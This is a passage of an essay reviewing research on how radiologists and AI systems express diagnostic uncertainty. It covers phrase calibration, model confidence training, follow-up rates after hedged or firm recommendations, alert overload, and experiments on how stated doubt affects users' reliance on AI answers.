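A standard correction for numerical forecasts might turn every 80% into 65%. A radiologist can't do that with "likely", so Wang and colleagues work out which phrases to replace with others. For each pair of phrases, they calculate how much the calibration error would change if the radiologist used one in place of the other. They then look for the set of replacements that lowers the error most, with a penalty for changing how often the radiologist uses each phrase. The technique, optimal transport, comes from the problem of moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest cost.

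The result is advice that a person can follow, which is to replace "present" and "likely" with "may" for oedema (fluid in the lungs), and "absent" with "may" for atelectasis. (One caption in the paper has "present" instead of "absent" for atelectasis, but that replacement would make underconfidence worse.) The replacements reduced the calibration error on reports kept aside for testing.

Sometimes the method recommends changing only a share of a phrase's uses, such as 30% of a writer's "likely" to "maybe". It doesn't specify which 30%, so the writer would have to choose at random, and the choice between the two words would give the referrer no information about the patient. Wang and colleagues chose settings that make such splits rare.

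A more serious objection is that good calibration doesn't make a verdict informative. In the invented example, a radiologist who wrote "52.5%" on all 200 X-rays would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide which patients to treat. Wang and colleagues warn against this and say radiologists shouldn't change every "present" to "maybe". They haven't tested whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it while dictating.

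A fixed vocabulary, such as the one specialists agreed on in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, would make it possible to check whether the words are accurate without a survey or a beta distribution.

### The same test for AI systems

Wang and colleagues also tested language models from 2024, since superseded, on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. They asked each model to answer and to give its confidence as either a number or one of 12 phrases. The table shows the calibration error for the three largest models before any correction.

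| Model | Science: number | Science: phrase | Misconceptions: number | Misconceptions: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

All three were better calibrated with phrases than with numbers. They answered only about a third of the misconception questions correctly, so an error of 0.5 means they stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Replacing their phrases with others reduced the error on those questions to between 0.04 and 0.10, about as well as standard numerical corrections did.

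The advantage of phrases depends on whose meanings the reader uses. GPT-4o supplied both the 12 phrases and their probabilities. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues took the phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The error on the science questions was then 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 with GPT-4o's phrases and meanings. A person who reads a model's "probably" as people ordinarily mean it would therefore be worse informed than the table suggests.

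Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found a similar mismatch. They combined earlier psychological studies into a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, and used it to interpret the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The phrases separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. The models also tended to use words such as "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. Duan and colleagues propose learning a separate value for each phrase from how often the model's answers were right when it used that phrase. This helps software that reads the answers, but a doctor would need a different table for each model.

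Developers can instead train the model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues had a small version of MedGemma, a medical model, write reports on chest X-rays and rate its confidence in each from 0 to 10. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 by comparing them with radiologists' reports. The average score was about 0.26 and the calibration error was 0.642, which implies an average stated confidence of around 90%.

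They then trained the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence *p* and the report's score *s*:

reward = *s* × log(*p*) + (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is *s*/*p* − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *s*. The model therefore gets the highest reward when it states the quality it should expect, and a heavy penalty when it is confident and wrong. Training cut the error to 0.106 and left the quality of the reports roughly unchanged. On X-rays from a different collection, the error was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model.

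In another version, the model rated each sentence it wrote. A radiologist's report supported 42% of all the sentences and 56% of those rated 8 or higher. Only 53 of 6,317 sentences received a 10, and 64% of those had support. Before training, the model had given 1,379 sentences a 10, and 45% of those had support. The trained model's ratings could help a radiologist decide where to look first, but they don't justify skipping the check, since about a third of the sentences rated 10 lacked support.

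### Appendicitis reports and what the patients had

CT reports on suspected appendicitis allow a more direct check, because surgeons remove many of the appendixes and pathologists examine them. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues followed the 983 patients in their Bangkok study to a final diagnosis, and 393 (40%) had appendicitis. The table shows how many patients in each category had appendicitis under the radiologists' original wording, after two other radiologists reread the uncertain reports, and under the two rule-based schemes.

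| Category | Original wording | After rereading | Rules, 6 mm cutoff | Rules, 7 mm cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 4 of 479 (0.8%) | 5 of 512 (1.0%) | 0 of 201 (0%) | 8 of 381 (2.1%) |
| Indeterminate | 54 of 152 (35.5%) | 53 of 119 (44.5%) | – | – |
| Possible | – | – | 48 of 383 (12.5%) | 41 of 211 (19.4%) |
| Probable | – | – | 49 of 70 (70.0%) | 48 of 63 (76.2%) |
| Positive | 335 of 352 (95.2%) | 335 of 352 (95.2%) | 296 of 329 (90.0%) | 296 of 328 (90.2%) |

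In the original wording, a clear "no" was almost always right, a clear "yes" was usually right, and about a third of the patients whose reports fell in between had appendicitis. Similarly, *Computerized tomography scan in acute appendicitis with eventual negative appendectomy* cites an earlier series in which 31% of 172 patients with equivocal scans had the disease. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites other studies in which radiologists' explicit certainty scores matched later pathology well, both for appendicitis and for the spread of prostate cancer.

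The rereading shows that some of the uncertainty came from the wording of the reports. When the two radiologists reclassified reports from the text alone, the share that were indeterminate fell from 15.5% to 12%. They reclassified 33 patients' reports as negative, and the counts imply that only one of those patients had appendicitis. A surgeon who had known what the reports meant could have been almost as sure about those 33 patients as about the clear negatives.

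For most of the other 119 patients, the doubt seems to have come from the scan. The typical appendix was 8 mm wide, compared with 6 mm in negative reports and 12 mm in positive ones. About half of these reports described a thickened wall, a sign of inflammation that was almost absent from the negative reports. Radiologists asked for correlation with the clinical picture in 33% of these reports, compared with 6% of negative reports and 1% of positive ones. Brady criticises this request as hedging, but an experienced reader can at least infer from it that the radiologist was unsure.

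The rule-based schemes leave more cases undecided, but they divide those cases into two groups that should be handled differently. With the 7 mm cutoff, 19% of "possible" cases and 76% of "probable" cases were appendicitis. Either figure is more useful to a surgeon than a single indeterminate group in which 35.5% have the disease. If "possible" counts as no and "probable" as yes, the 7 mm scheme was right in 90.2% of cases, compared with 91.0% to 92.4% for the reread reports.

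The comparison was also somewhat biased against the rules because the researchers took signs of inflammation from the written reports and counted any unmentioned sign as absent. If a radiologist saw inflamed fat but didn't mention it, the omission lowered the scheme's estimate.

The study can't show whether each phrase was well calibrated, because its "positive" group included both reports that used "likely" and reports that gave "appendicitis" without qualification. If the unqualified reports were nearly always right, "likely" could have been right much less than 95% of the time.

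### Why radiologists express uncertainty

Larger archives have no final diagnoses, but researchers can use them to see when radiologists express doubt. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, searched the conclusions of 642,569 reports that 171 radiologists wrote at one academic centre between 2011 and 2015. They looked for terms such as "likely", "could", "versus" and "suggestive", and found at least one in 33.8% of reports. The search doesn't distinguish hedging from a clear statement of uncertainty. Still, when two radiologists who hadn't seen the list of terms judged samples of the reports, the search results matched their judgments 91% and 84% of the time.

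The share was highest in chest imaging (55.0%) and abdominal imaging (54.1%), and lowest among general radiologists (29.5%). It was 40.3% for inpatients, 34.6% for emergency department patients and 28.0% for outpatients. The higher rate for inpatients was no longer significant once Callen and colleagues adjusted for specialty and report length.

Individual radiologists expressed doubt in 20% to 55% of their reports, and the rates varied even within a specialty. Experience didn't explain the differences, although the researchers could test this in only 20 radiologists. An expression of doubt from a radiologist who rarely uses one probably deserves more attention than the same words from one who uses them in every second report, but a referrer who doesn't know the radiologist can't adjust for this.

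Poor images are one reason for uncertainty. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected 103,592 spoken readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who thought aloud as they read. They hedged in 44.2% of readings when the image was good and 84.1% when it was poor. They also hedged more when they described several findings, and more about pneumonia (78.1%) than about pneumothorax, or air around the lung (47.7%).

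Hedged readings were only slightly less accurate than confident ones, so these patterns offer a recipient little reassurance. Sharma and colleagues compared each reading with the patient's original report. Their published figures imply that 42% of confident readings agreed with the report, compared with 37% of hedged ones. They counted a match between confidence and agreement if a confident reading agreed with the report or a hedged one disagreed. By this measure, 54.3% of readings matched, compared with about 52% if hedging had been unrelated to agreement.

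This is weaker evidence against hedging than it seems. The original report was one radiologist's opinion and may have been wrong, and a hedge about one finding made the whole reading count as hedged. People thinking aloud probably also voice doubts that they would leave out of a report. But the result suggests that a hedge somewhere in a reading isn't a good guide to whether the reading is wrong.

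Doctors who order scans sometimes contribute to the uncertainty in the reports. AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, describes a University of Chicago analysis of more than 44,000 reports that found more hedging when the ordering doctor gave no meaningful reason for the scan. The site doesn't give the size of the difference. A missing reason could plausibly lead to hedging, because a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever can favour pneumonia over other causes of the same shadow.

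Software may be able to supply some of the missing history. In a study published in August 2026, language models used patients' records to write fuller reasons for a scan than the referring doctors had given, according to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*. This result doesn't show whether radiologists who receive those summaries write more definite or more accurate reports.

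### Whether different words would have changed the decision

Medical records also show what doctors did after reading a report. Ridley's *Patient follow-up rates may fall if radiologists hedge* describes an analysis of reports from 2010 to 2014 by the University of Washington and Philips Healthcare. In that analysis, 78% of patients had a follow-up test when radiologists recommended it without conditions, compared with 44% when they attached a condition. This difference alone doesn't show that the wording affected what doctors did.

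Martin Gunn, who presented the analysis, thought the wording itself had only a small effect. In Gunn's view, radiologists probably attach conditions when they think the follow-up matters less, and the referrers may have made the same judgment. If so, stronger wording would have led to more tests for patients who needed them less.

The appendicitis study raises the same problem. Surgeons operated on 3.1% of patients whose reports were negative after rereading, 61.3% of those whose reports were still indeterminate, and 97.7% of those with positive reports. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise wording may have led to some unnecessary operations. Of the 433 patients who had surgery, 40 did not have appendicitis. Of those 40, 20 had reports that remained indeterminate even after two radiologists reread them, and 11 had negative reports, a group that includes the 33 reports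 the rereading clarified. Clearer wording in those 33 reports could therefore have prevented at most 11 unnecessary operations, and perhaps none.

The surgeons could also examine the patients and use blood tests, which pointed more strongly to infection in patients with indeterminate reports than in those with negative ones. A surgeon might therefore have operated on the same patient whether the report said "cannot be excluded" or "probably normal". To separate the effect of the wording from that of the illness, a researcher would have to give doctors the same case with different wordings and compare their decisions.

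## What happens in practice with urgent alerts, recommendations and consultation

A referrer can dispute a radiologist's report only after receiving and reading it, and hospitals can't count on either happening. When a finding is serious, radiologists often supplement the written description by sending an alert, recommending a next step or talking to the referrer directly. Researchers have observed how referrers respond in ordinary practice.

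### Sorting findings by urgency

In 2014 a working group of the American College of Radiology listed the findings that call for more than a routine report. It sorted them into three categories by how soon the referring clinician needs to know about them.

| Category | Time limit | Examples | How the referrer should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Bleeding inside the skull | Direct conversation |
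| 2 | Hours | Pneumothorax, appendicitis | Conversation, or another channel the hospital has agreed on |
| 3 | Days | Cirrhosis, probable cancer that poses no immediate danger | Any channel that confirms the referrer received the message and grasped its importance |

Visser, de Vries and Kors (2020), in *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports*, tested these categories at a large university hospital in Rotterdam. Two radiologists independently read 1,000 randomly chosen reports and put each into one of the three categories, or into a fourth for reports that needed no alert. They disagreed about 188 reports (19%), with a kappa of 0.62. In 148 of these, their choices were only one category apart, but that can decide whether the referrer gets an alert. The published counts show that in 132 of the 188 cases, one radiologist would have sent an alert and the other would not.

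Missing information explains some of the disagreement. The radiologists were two categories apart on 40 reports, and on 26 of those they differed over whether the finding was already known. This affected the category because the working group wanted alerts only for findings that are new or have clearly worsened. The radiologists in the test couldn't see earlier reports, which a radiologist at work usually can, so the test probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat.

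After the two resolved their disagreements, 32.5% of all reports qualified for an alert, as did 46% of the 109 reports from the emergency department. Earlier studies at other hospitals had found lower shares of such findings, between 1.5% and 13.1%, perhaps because they defined them more narrowly.

One of the radiologists then reviewed the 325 qualifying reports again, taking into account why the doctor had ordered the scan. If a patient has a fever and a cough and the doctor suspects pneumonia, an X-ray that shows pneumonia needs no alert. If the doctor suspected a pneumothorax instead, the pneumonia does need one. On this basis the radiologist dropped 230 of the 325 alerts, which left alerts on 9.5% of all reports. This was one person's judgment, but it suggests that about seven in ten alerts under the official lists would have told the doctor little that was unexpected, because a list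 of findings can't take account of what the doctor already believes.

### Too many alerts

McCoubrie compares a radiologist who sends too many alerts to the boy who cried wolf. A referrer who has learned that most alerts contain nothing unexpected has good reason to delay opening the next one or to skim it. But in McCoubrie's experience of negligence cases, radiologists take the blame for alerts they failed to send or sent too slowly, so a defensive radiologist flags every abnormality.

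Alerts also change how referrers treat reports without one. If serious findings are flagged, an unflagged report seems to contain nothing important, and the referrer may not open it. McCoubrie gives examples of unflagged reports that a doctor still needs to read. A scan may be normal but come with important advice, or show something minor that needs a follow-up. The result may also be normal only because the test is poor at detecting the suspected disease. A doctor who doesn't read that last kind of report will treat weak evidence against the disease as strong.

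The evidence that overload causes this neglect is mostly professional experience. Radiologists who advised a British safety investigation, HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, agreed that clinicians take less notice of alerts when there are too many. One described a culture of reading only the flagged reports. Some researchers have counted unread alerts, but to blame overload they would have to show that the share left unread rises as clinicians receive more alerts. HSIB cites a study of email alerts for important but non-urgent findings, in which referring doctors never viewed 20% of the reports. According to *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology*, clinicians read only 17 of 29 reports for which the radiologist had sent a special notice or telephoned.

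The same problem arises when software raises the alert. In an invented example, a program checks 1,000 head scans, of which 50 show bleeding. It detects 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. It therefore sends 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alerts are correct. Five of the 860 scans without an alert also show bleeding. Doctors may tire of the false alerts and dismiss some of the correct ones. They may also miss the five unflagged bleeds if they rely on the program.

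Many radiology departments have no agreed practice. McCoubrie reports a poll of 96 delegates at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, in which 49% had a system for communicating urgent results and 45% had no formal policy. Most (53%) didn't sort their alerts into types. While 89% would contact the referrer about an unexpected abnormality, only 53% would do so about an unexpected cancer. Since an unexpected cancer is an unexpected abnormality, some delegates must have understood the questions differently, and the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, a referrer who deals with several departments can't assume that not getting a call means the same thing in each.

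### A cancer report that nobody acted on

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) centred its investigation on the case of a 76-year-old woman who went to an English emergency department with chest pain in July 2017. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack. A junior doctor looked at her chest X-ray and wrote "lung fields clear". Within six days, a cardiologist had widened the blocked artery and she was at home.

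A radiologist reported the X-ray 12 days after it was taken. The report described a 45 mm opacity "which may represent a right lung base mass", meaning a possible cancer, but recommended no next step. At first, the hospital's procedure for unexpected findings worked as intended. An administrator carried a printout to the emergency department, where a consultant saw that the patient was now under a cardiologist's care. The consultant wrote to the cardiologist, copied in the family doctor, and also emailed the cardiologist.

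Neither doctor received the letter. The cardiologist opened the email but couldn't remember reading it. He had just come back from three weeks' leave to hundreds of messages, received 50 to 100 more each day, and was on call for emergencies. Almost three months passed before the family doctor came across the report. The patient died the following January. The hospital concluded that she had probably been too ill for curative treatment anyway, but that earlier care might have eased her symptoms or modestly prolonged her life.

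HSIB found no evidence that the wording of the report contributed to the incident. Everyone known to have read it understood it, and the hospital's head of radiology doubted that any referrer would have been unsure what to do. The investigators also reviewed other serious incidents, including 41 delayed diagnoses of lung cancer, and found none in which the language of a report had played a part. These findings are a useful check on the surveys of certainty phrases, because they suggest that the worst failures happen before anyone can misread a phrase. But incident records probably understate the role of wording, because a doctor who takes "may represent" too lightly and does nothing is unlikely to notice the mistake or report it.

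The investigators concluded that opening a message is poor evidence that someone has read it, so the person who will act on the finding should have to acknowledge it in a separate step. They also concluded that alerts should go to a shared inbox that a named member of staff checks each day, since any individual may be on leave. Sending copies to more people can make matters worse, because each may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

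In 2022 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the British medical specialties, published a much shorter list of reports that should trigger an alert: unexpected cancers, critical findings and significant corrections to earlier reports. It also advised hospitals to set up teams to coordinate results. McCoubrie looked for a hospital with such a team and couldn't find one.

### Firm recommendations and soft ones

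McCoubrie gives radiologists two pieces of advice that are hard to reconcile. The first is to soften their recommendations, except in clear-cut cases and emergencies, with phrases such as "suggest" or "may consider", which leave the referrer room to decide otherwise. The second is to avoid conditional wording, because referrers are more likely to follow a recommendation worded in absolute terms.

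The second piece of advice is based on a study by Harvey, Wu and colleagues (2015), *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate*. They searched all 29,138 outpatient chest X-ray reports from 2008 at one academic hospital and found 1,316 that recommended a chest CT. They classed a recommendation as conditional if it depended on the referrer's clinical judgment and absolute otherwise. Within 90 days, 67.8% of patients with an absolute recommendation had the CT, compared with 45.8% of those with a conditional one.

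*Effect of Recommendation Phrasing on Yield and Compliance of Radiologist-recommended Chest CT* (Vartanians, Alkasab and colleagues, 2011) is an earlier analysis of what are evidently the same X-rays, with a year of follow-up instead of 90 days. The gap was still almost 20 points (73.1% against 53.6%), so most of the patients who missed the CT after a conditional recommendation weren't simply having it later. The analysis also included 1,671 X-rays whose reports didn't recommend a CT, and 32% of those patients had one within a year. Presumably, then, some of the patients whose doctors seemed to follow the advice would have had the scan without it.

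Both teams found that the CT scans were about equally productive after either kind of wording. In the earlier analysis, 37% of scans after a direct recommendation and about a third of those after a conditional one showed something that needed treatment or further imaging. These similar rates do not establish that the two groups of patients were equally ill, or that conditional wording caused doctors to miss disease. Vartanians and colleagues lean toward that conclusion when they warn that less compliance is likely to delay important diagnoses.

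The figures cover only the patients who had the scan, so they don't establish this. Suppose radiologists recommend a CT conditionally for 100 patients. Doctors order 50 of the scans, and 17 show something important, a yield of 34%. If the doctors chose the 50 at random, about 17 of the patients they didn't scan also have something important. If they chose well, perhaps only one does. The yield is the same in both cases, but in the second the conditional wording let the doctors use what they knew about the patients and spared 49 people a needless scan.

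No one assigned the wordings at random either, so the wording and the follow-up may both reflect how worrying the X-ray looked, which is how Martin Gunn explained the similar gap at the University of Washington.

Later studies disagree about whether firm wording is associated with more follow-up. *Factors Affecting Adherence to Outpatient Radiology Report Recommendations* (Kavandi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examined 255 recommendations from three weeks in 2019. Referrers followed 166 of them (65%), more often when the wording was strong and unconditional. Of the 166, 148 (89%) were unconditional. Readers can easily mistake this percentage for the share of unconditional recommendations that referrers followed.

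*The fate of radiology report recommendations at a pediatric medical center* (Lee, Otero and Whitehead, 2017) found a similar overall rate, with doctors following 69% of 453 recommendations at a children's hospital in Washington, D.C. But the strength of the wording made no measurable difference, according to Applied Radiology's *Snapshot study*. Doctors followed recommendations most often in the emergency department and least often for outpatients, who have usually gone home by the time the report arrives.

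The French doctors surveyed by Kassab and colleagues gave a more favorable account of their own behavior, with 86% saying they often or always followed recommendations for more imaging. They were less receptive to advice about treatment, which 21% considered outside the radiologist's role. McCoubrie cites a survey of 18 doctors who order PET-CT scans, in which treatment advice was among the least welcome, especially when the radiologist phrased it as an instruction.

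Part of the conflict between firm and soft wording comes from putting very different sentences in the same category. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention to Improve the Clarity* lists conditional language as a source of confusion in recommendations, along with vague language, a missing time frame or reason, and several options with no indication of which is best. "Consider CT if clinically indicated" has most of these faults. An alternative for the nodule in the invented X-ray report is "CT within two weeks, unless an older film from elsewhere shows the same nodule." This is also conditional, but it gives the doctor a default action and the fact that would justify doing something else. None of these studies compared the two kinds of condition, so the lower follow-up after conditional wording is a weak reason to stop stating conditions that a referrer can check.

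### What happened when referrers did not follow the advice

Following more recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. *Recommendations for additional imaging of abdominal imaging examinations* (Heinz, Kwee and Yakar, 2019) covers 2,225 scans from other hospitals, which specialists in Groningen, in the Netherlands, read a second time. Referring doctors followed 138 of the specialists' 246 recommendations for more imaging.

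| Effect on the patient's treatment | Followed (138) | Not followed (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed it, or would have | 43 | 1 |
| No change | 47 | 9 |
| Impossible to tell | 48 | 98 |

The extra imaging changed treatment in 43 of the 138 cases (31.2%), or nearly half of those in which the effect could be determined. For the 108 recommendations that doctors didn't follow, the researchers could determine the effect in only ten cases, because the other 98 patients never had the scan that would have settled the matter. The corresponding figure among those ten is one. Dividing by all 108 gives 0.9%, which makes the doctors seem better at judging which recommendations to ignore than the data can show.

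Heinz and colleagues also note that radiologists with four years' experience or less made 36 of the 43 recommendations that changed treatment. This is because they made most of the recommendations that doctors followed. By the published counts, 33% of their followed recommendations changed treatment, compared with 25% for more experienced colleagues, who had only 28 followed recommendations.

Extra scans seem to matter more often for patients in hospital. *Radiologists' Recommendations for Additional Imaging on Inpatient CT Studies* (Hanley, Lotfi and colleagues, 2017) found that doctors carried out 24 of 67 recommended scans, and 18 of those 24 changed the treatment plan. Of the remaining scans, doctors put off about a third until after the patient had left hospital, judged 14% unnecessary and recorded no reason for 39%.

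Medical records often don't show why a recommendation was not carried out. At the Washington children's hospital, the notes mentioned only 19 of the 140 recommendations that nobody carried out. *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations* reports that doctors at one centre did not carry out 53% of recommendations, and that the records gave no specific reason in 72% of those cases. Researchers therefore can't tell from the records whether a doctor read the advice and disagreed for a good reason or never opened the report. If hospitals asked referrers for a one-line reason when they decline a recommendation, researchers could tell the two apart, and radiologists would learn why their advice was declined.

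### Talking to the radiologist

A conversation lets the referrer give such reasons before the decision. *In-Person Communication Between Radiologists and Acute Care Surgeons Leads to Significant Alterations* (Dickerson, Alam and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which surgeons and radiologists reviewed emergency surgery patients together. AuntMinnie's *Can we talk?* describes the procedure. The radiologists could ask about a patient's history and what the surgeons planned to do with the scan, and the surgeons could ask questions in return. The senior radiologist then reread the original report and revised the recommendation if necessary, and the senior surgeon stated a diagnosis and treatment plan.

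The surgeons changed both their diagnosis and their plan in 43% of cases. Of these 43 changes, 20 affected the patient's immediate treatment. In AuntMinnie's *Personal touch matters with referring physicians*, Matthew Davenport, one of the researchers, explains the result by saying that one-way written reports "do not permit an exchange of ideas" and can't reflect information that emerges later.

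This explanation is plausible, and the number of changes is large. But some changes of plan can be for the worse, and the count doesn't distinguish them from improvements. The discussion also gave everyone a second look at the case. To isolate the value of talking, a study would need to have some surgeons reread the report and reconsider the patient alone for the same length of time.

Team meetings raise the same difficulty. *Multidisciplinary Imaging Review Conference Improves Neuro-oncology Radiation Treatment Planning and Follow-up* describes meetings to review the scans of 118 patients, most of them with malignant tumours. The interpretation changed in a major way for 32% of patients and in a minor way for 14%. It changed for 54% of patients whose scans came from other institutions and 30% of those with only in-house scans, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes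 probably came from another specialist reading the scan, which would have helped even without a discussion.

The evidence on telephone calls is mixed. In the study by Kavandi and colleagues, the median time to the follow-up scan was 28 days when someone had contacted the referrer directly and 70 days otherwise. Lee and colleagues found no link between calls and whether doctors carried out a recommendation. Hanley and colleagues conclude that calling makes follow-through more likely, but their odds ratio (2.09) is for the link between a call and the radiologist making a recommendation. Radiologists also tend to call about the most urgent cases, which would be followed up faster even without a call. If the referrer has no chance to respond, a call to deliver a result is just a more noticeable alert.

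Conversations with clinicians often take radiologists away from other work. In the Swiss survey by Gunzer and colleagues, 18 of 21 neuroradiologists said that calls from clinicians disturbed them for at least half of their reporting time. These interruptions could cause errors in other patients' reports, and a study of only the patients being discussed would not detect those errors.

In a survey of clinicians in Johannesburg by Tshalibe, Adrigwe and Lucas (2023), *Clinicians' perspective of picture archiving and communication systems*, 367 of 372 agreed that digital access to images had made consultation easier. The question covered consultation with "other clinicians and/or radiologists", so they may mostly have been talking to each other. Digital images may still have reduced contact with radiologists by making a visit to the radiology department unnecessary. Just over half of the interns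 opened only the reports, while nearly all the senior doctors also looked at the images, so the least experienced doctors depended most on what the radiologist wrote.

Some referrers can't reach the radiologist at all. The *ESR teleradiology survey* (2016) asked members of the European Society of Radiology about radiologists who read scans from another site. While 53.8% said that doctors could telephone the off-site radiologist at any hour, 16.3% said there was no way to discuss results and 15.7% didn't know. Only 17.8% said that the off-site radiologist could see all the relevant patient records. When the two can't question each other, the referrer has a specialist's conclusion and few ways to test it, much like a doctor who receives a label from an AI system.

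### An AI summary before the appointment

Clinicians at one Boston clinic have used an AI verdict that gave them more to check. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The patient's clinician received a summary and the full transcript, including a list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also drafted a treatment plan, which the researchers did not show to the patient or the clinician.

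The clinicians found the material useful and felt better prepared. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it among the first three items in 75%. Independent evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

Clinicians can check the package more easily than most referrers can check a radiologist's report. A clinician who doubts a line in the summary can compare it with what the patient typed, then ask the patient, who is about to come in.

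But the arrangement makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, and the clinician who wrote the first entries had access to AMIE's list. If a clinician followed the list to a wrong diagnosis that nobody corrected, the researchers would have counted AMIE as right. The comparison of quality is also hard to interpret, because the clinicians may have borrowed from AMIE's list for their own.

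All the clinicians in the study could see AMIE's material, so there was no comparison group. Clinicians could feel better prepared whether they were making better decisions or rubber-stamping AMIE's suggestions. The most informative patients would be the ten or so whose final diagnosis was missing from AMIE's list. Someone looked beyond the list to find those diagnoses, perhaps at the first appointment and perhaps weeks later. Researchers could find out whether the list delayed clinicians by randomly assigning a second group to see similar patients without it.

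## Experiments on stated uncertainty and on declining to answer

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Kim, Liao and colleagues, is an early and widely cited experiment on how sure an AI system sounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see different forms of the same verdict, and they knew in advance which verdicts were wrong.

### First-person and impersonal doubt

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Everyone could search the web, and 114 of them had no AI system. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written in July 2023, four right and four wrong, with links to sources. For one group, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with impersonal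 doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

When the AI system expressed doubt in the first person, people's agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8% and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but these changes could be due to chance. People who had no AI system were 74.2% accurate, and nearly all of them searched the web.

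The table shows separately how often people followed right and wrong verdicts. Each question had only two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong verdict gave the right answer. The last row shows how often people with no AI system gave the same answer as the verdict.

| Group | Verdict | Same answer when the AI was right | Same answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt in any answer | Plain | 88.5% | 67.0% |
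| First-person doubt in half | Plain | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person doubt in half | Doubtful | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal doubt in half | Plain | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal doubt in half | Doubtful | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI system | None | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Both kinds of doubt reduced adherence to wrong verdicts more than to right ones, as a useful form should. But people who read a wrong answer presented with doubt still gave that answer about half the time, compared with about a third for people who never saw it.

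The first-person group also followed fewer of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt (56%, compared with 67% in the group that never saw any doubt). They may have concluded from "I'm not sure" that the whole system was unreliable. They were also less willing to rely on it in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25). These breakdowns are rough, because each is based on only four questions.

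Microsoft has since included first-person doubt as an example in its design guidance for AI products. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with the product's own users.

### Why doubt has to track error

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express uncertainty, so the uncertainty did not indicate which answers were wrong. It still improved participants' accuracy because the AI system was wrong half the time, and almost anything that made people more sceptical would have helped. With a more accurate system, the same expressions of uncertainty could reduce accuracy.

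The table allows a rough estimate of when that happens. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. Let *d*ᵣ be the amount by which doubt lowers adherence to right verdicts, and *d*𝓌 the amount by which it lowers adherence to wrong ones. Adding doubt loses *p* × *d*ᵣ correct decisions and gains (1 − *p*) × *d*𝓌, so it helps only if

*p* < *d*𝓌 ÷ (*d*𝓌 + *d*ᵣ)

For first-person doubt, this gives 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%. For impersonal doubt, it gives 15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%. On these figures, a system should express doubt only when its answer is less likely to be right than the percentage for that kind of doubt.

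If a system that is right 90% of the time attached impersonal doubt to 100 of its answers at random, its readers would make about nine more mistakes than if it had expressed no doubt. If only 30 of those 100 answers were right, they would make about seven fewer. The thresholds are imprecise, and people who had learned that a system's doubts were usually justified would probably respond more strongly. But the calculation shows the weakness of a warning under every answer, which can't help readers tell wrong answers from right ones.

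### Experiments with the model's own uncertainty

Later researchers replaced the random doubt with the model's own estimates. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions adapted from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had written the answers, and four were right. The participants had degrees but did not work in medicine.

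One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw one percentage for the whole answer, and a third saw a percentage for each step of the argument. For the fourth, the software shaded each word red, using a deeper shade for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown | Follows right verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Gap | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
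| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 points | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 points | 61.7% |
| One per step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 points | 64.6% |
| One per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 points | 64.8% |

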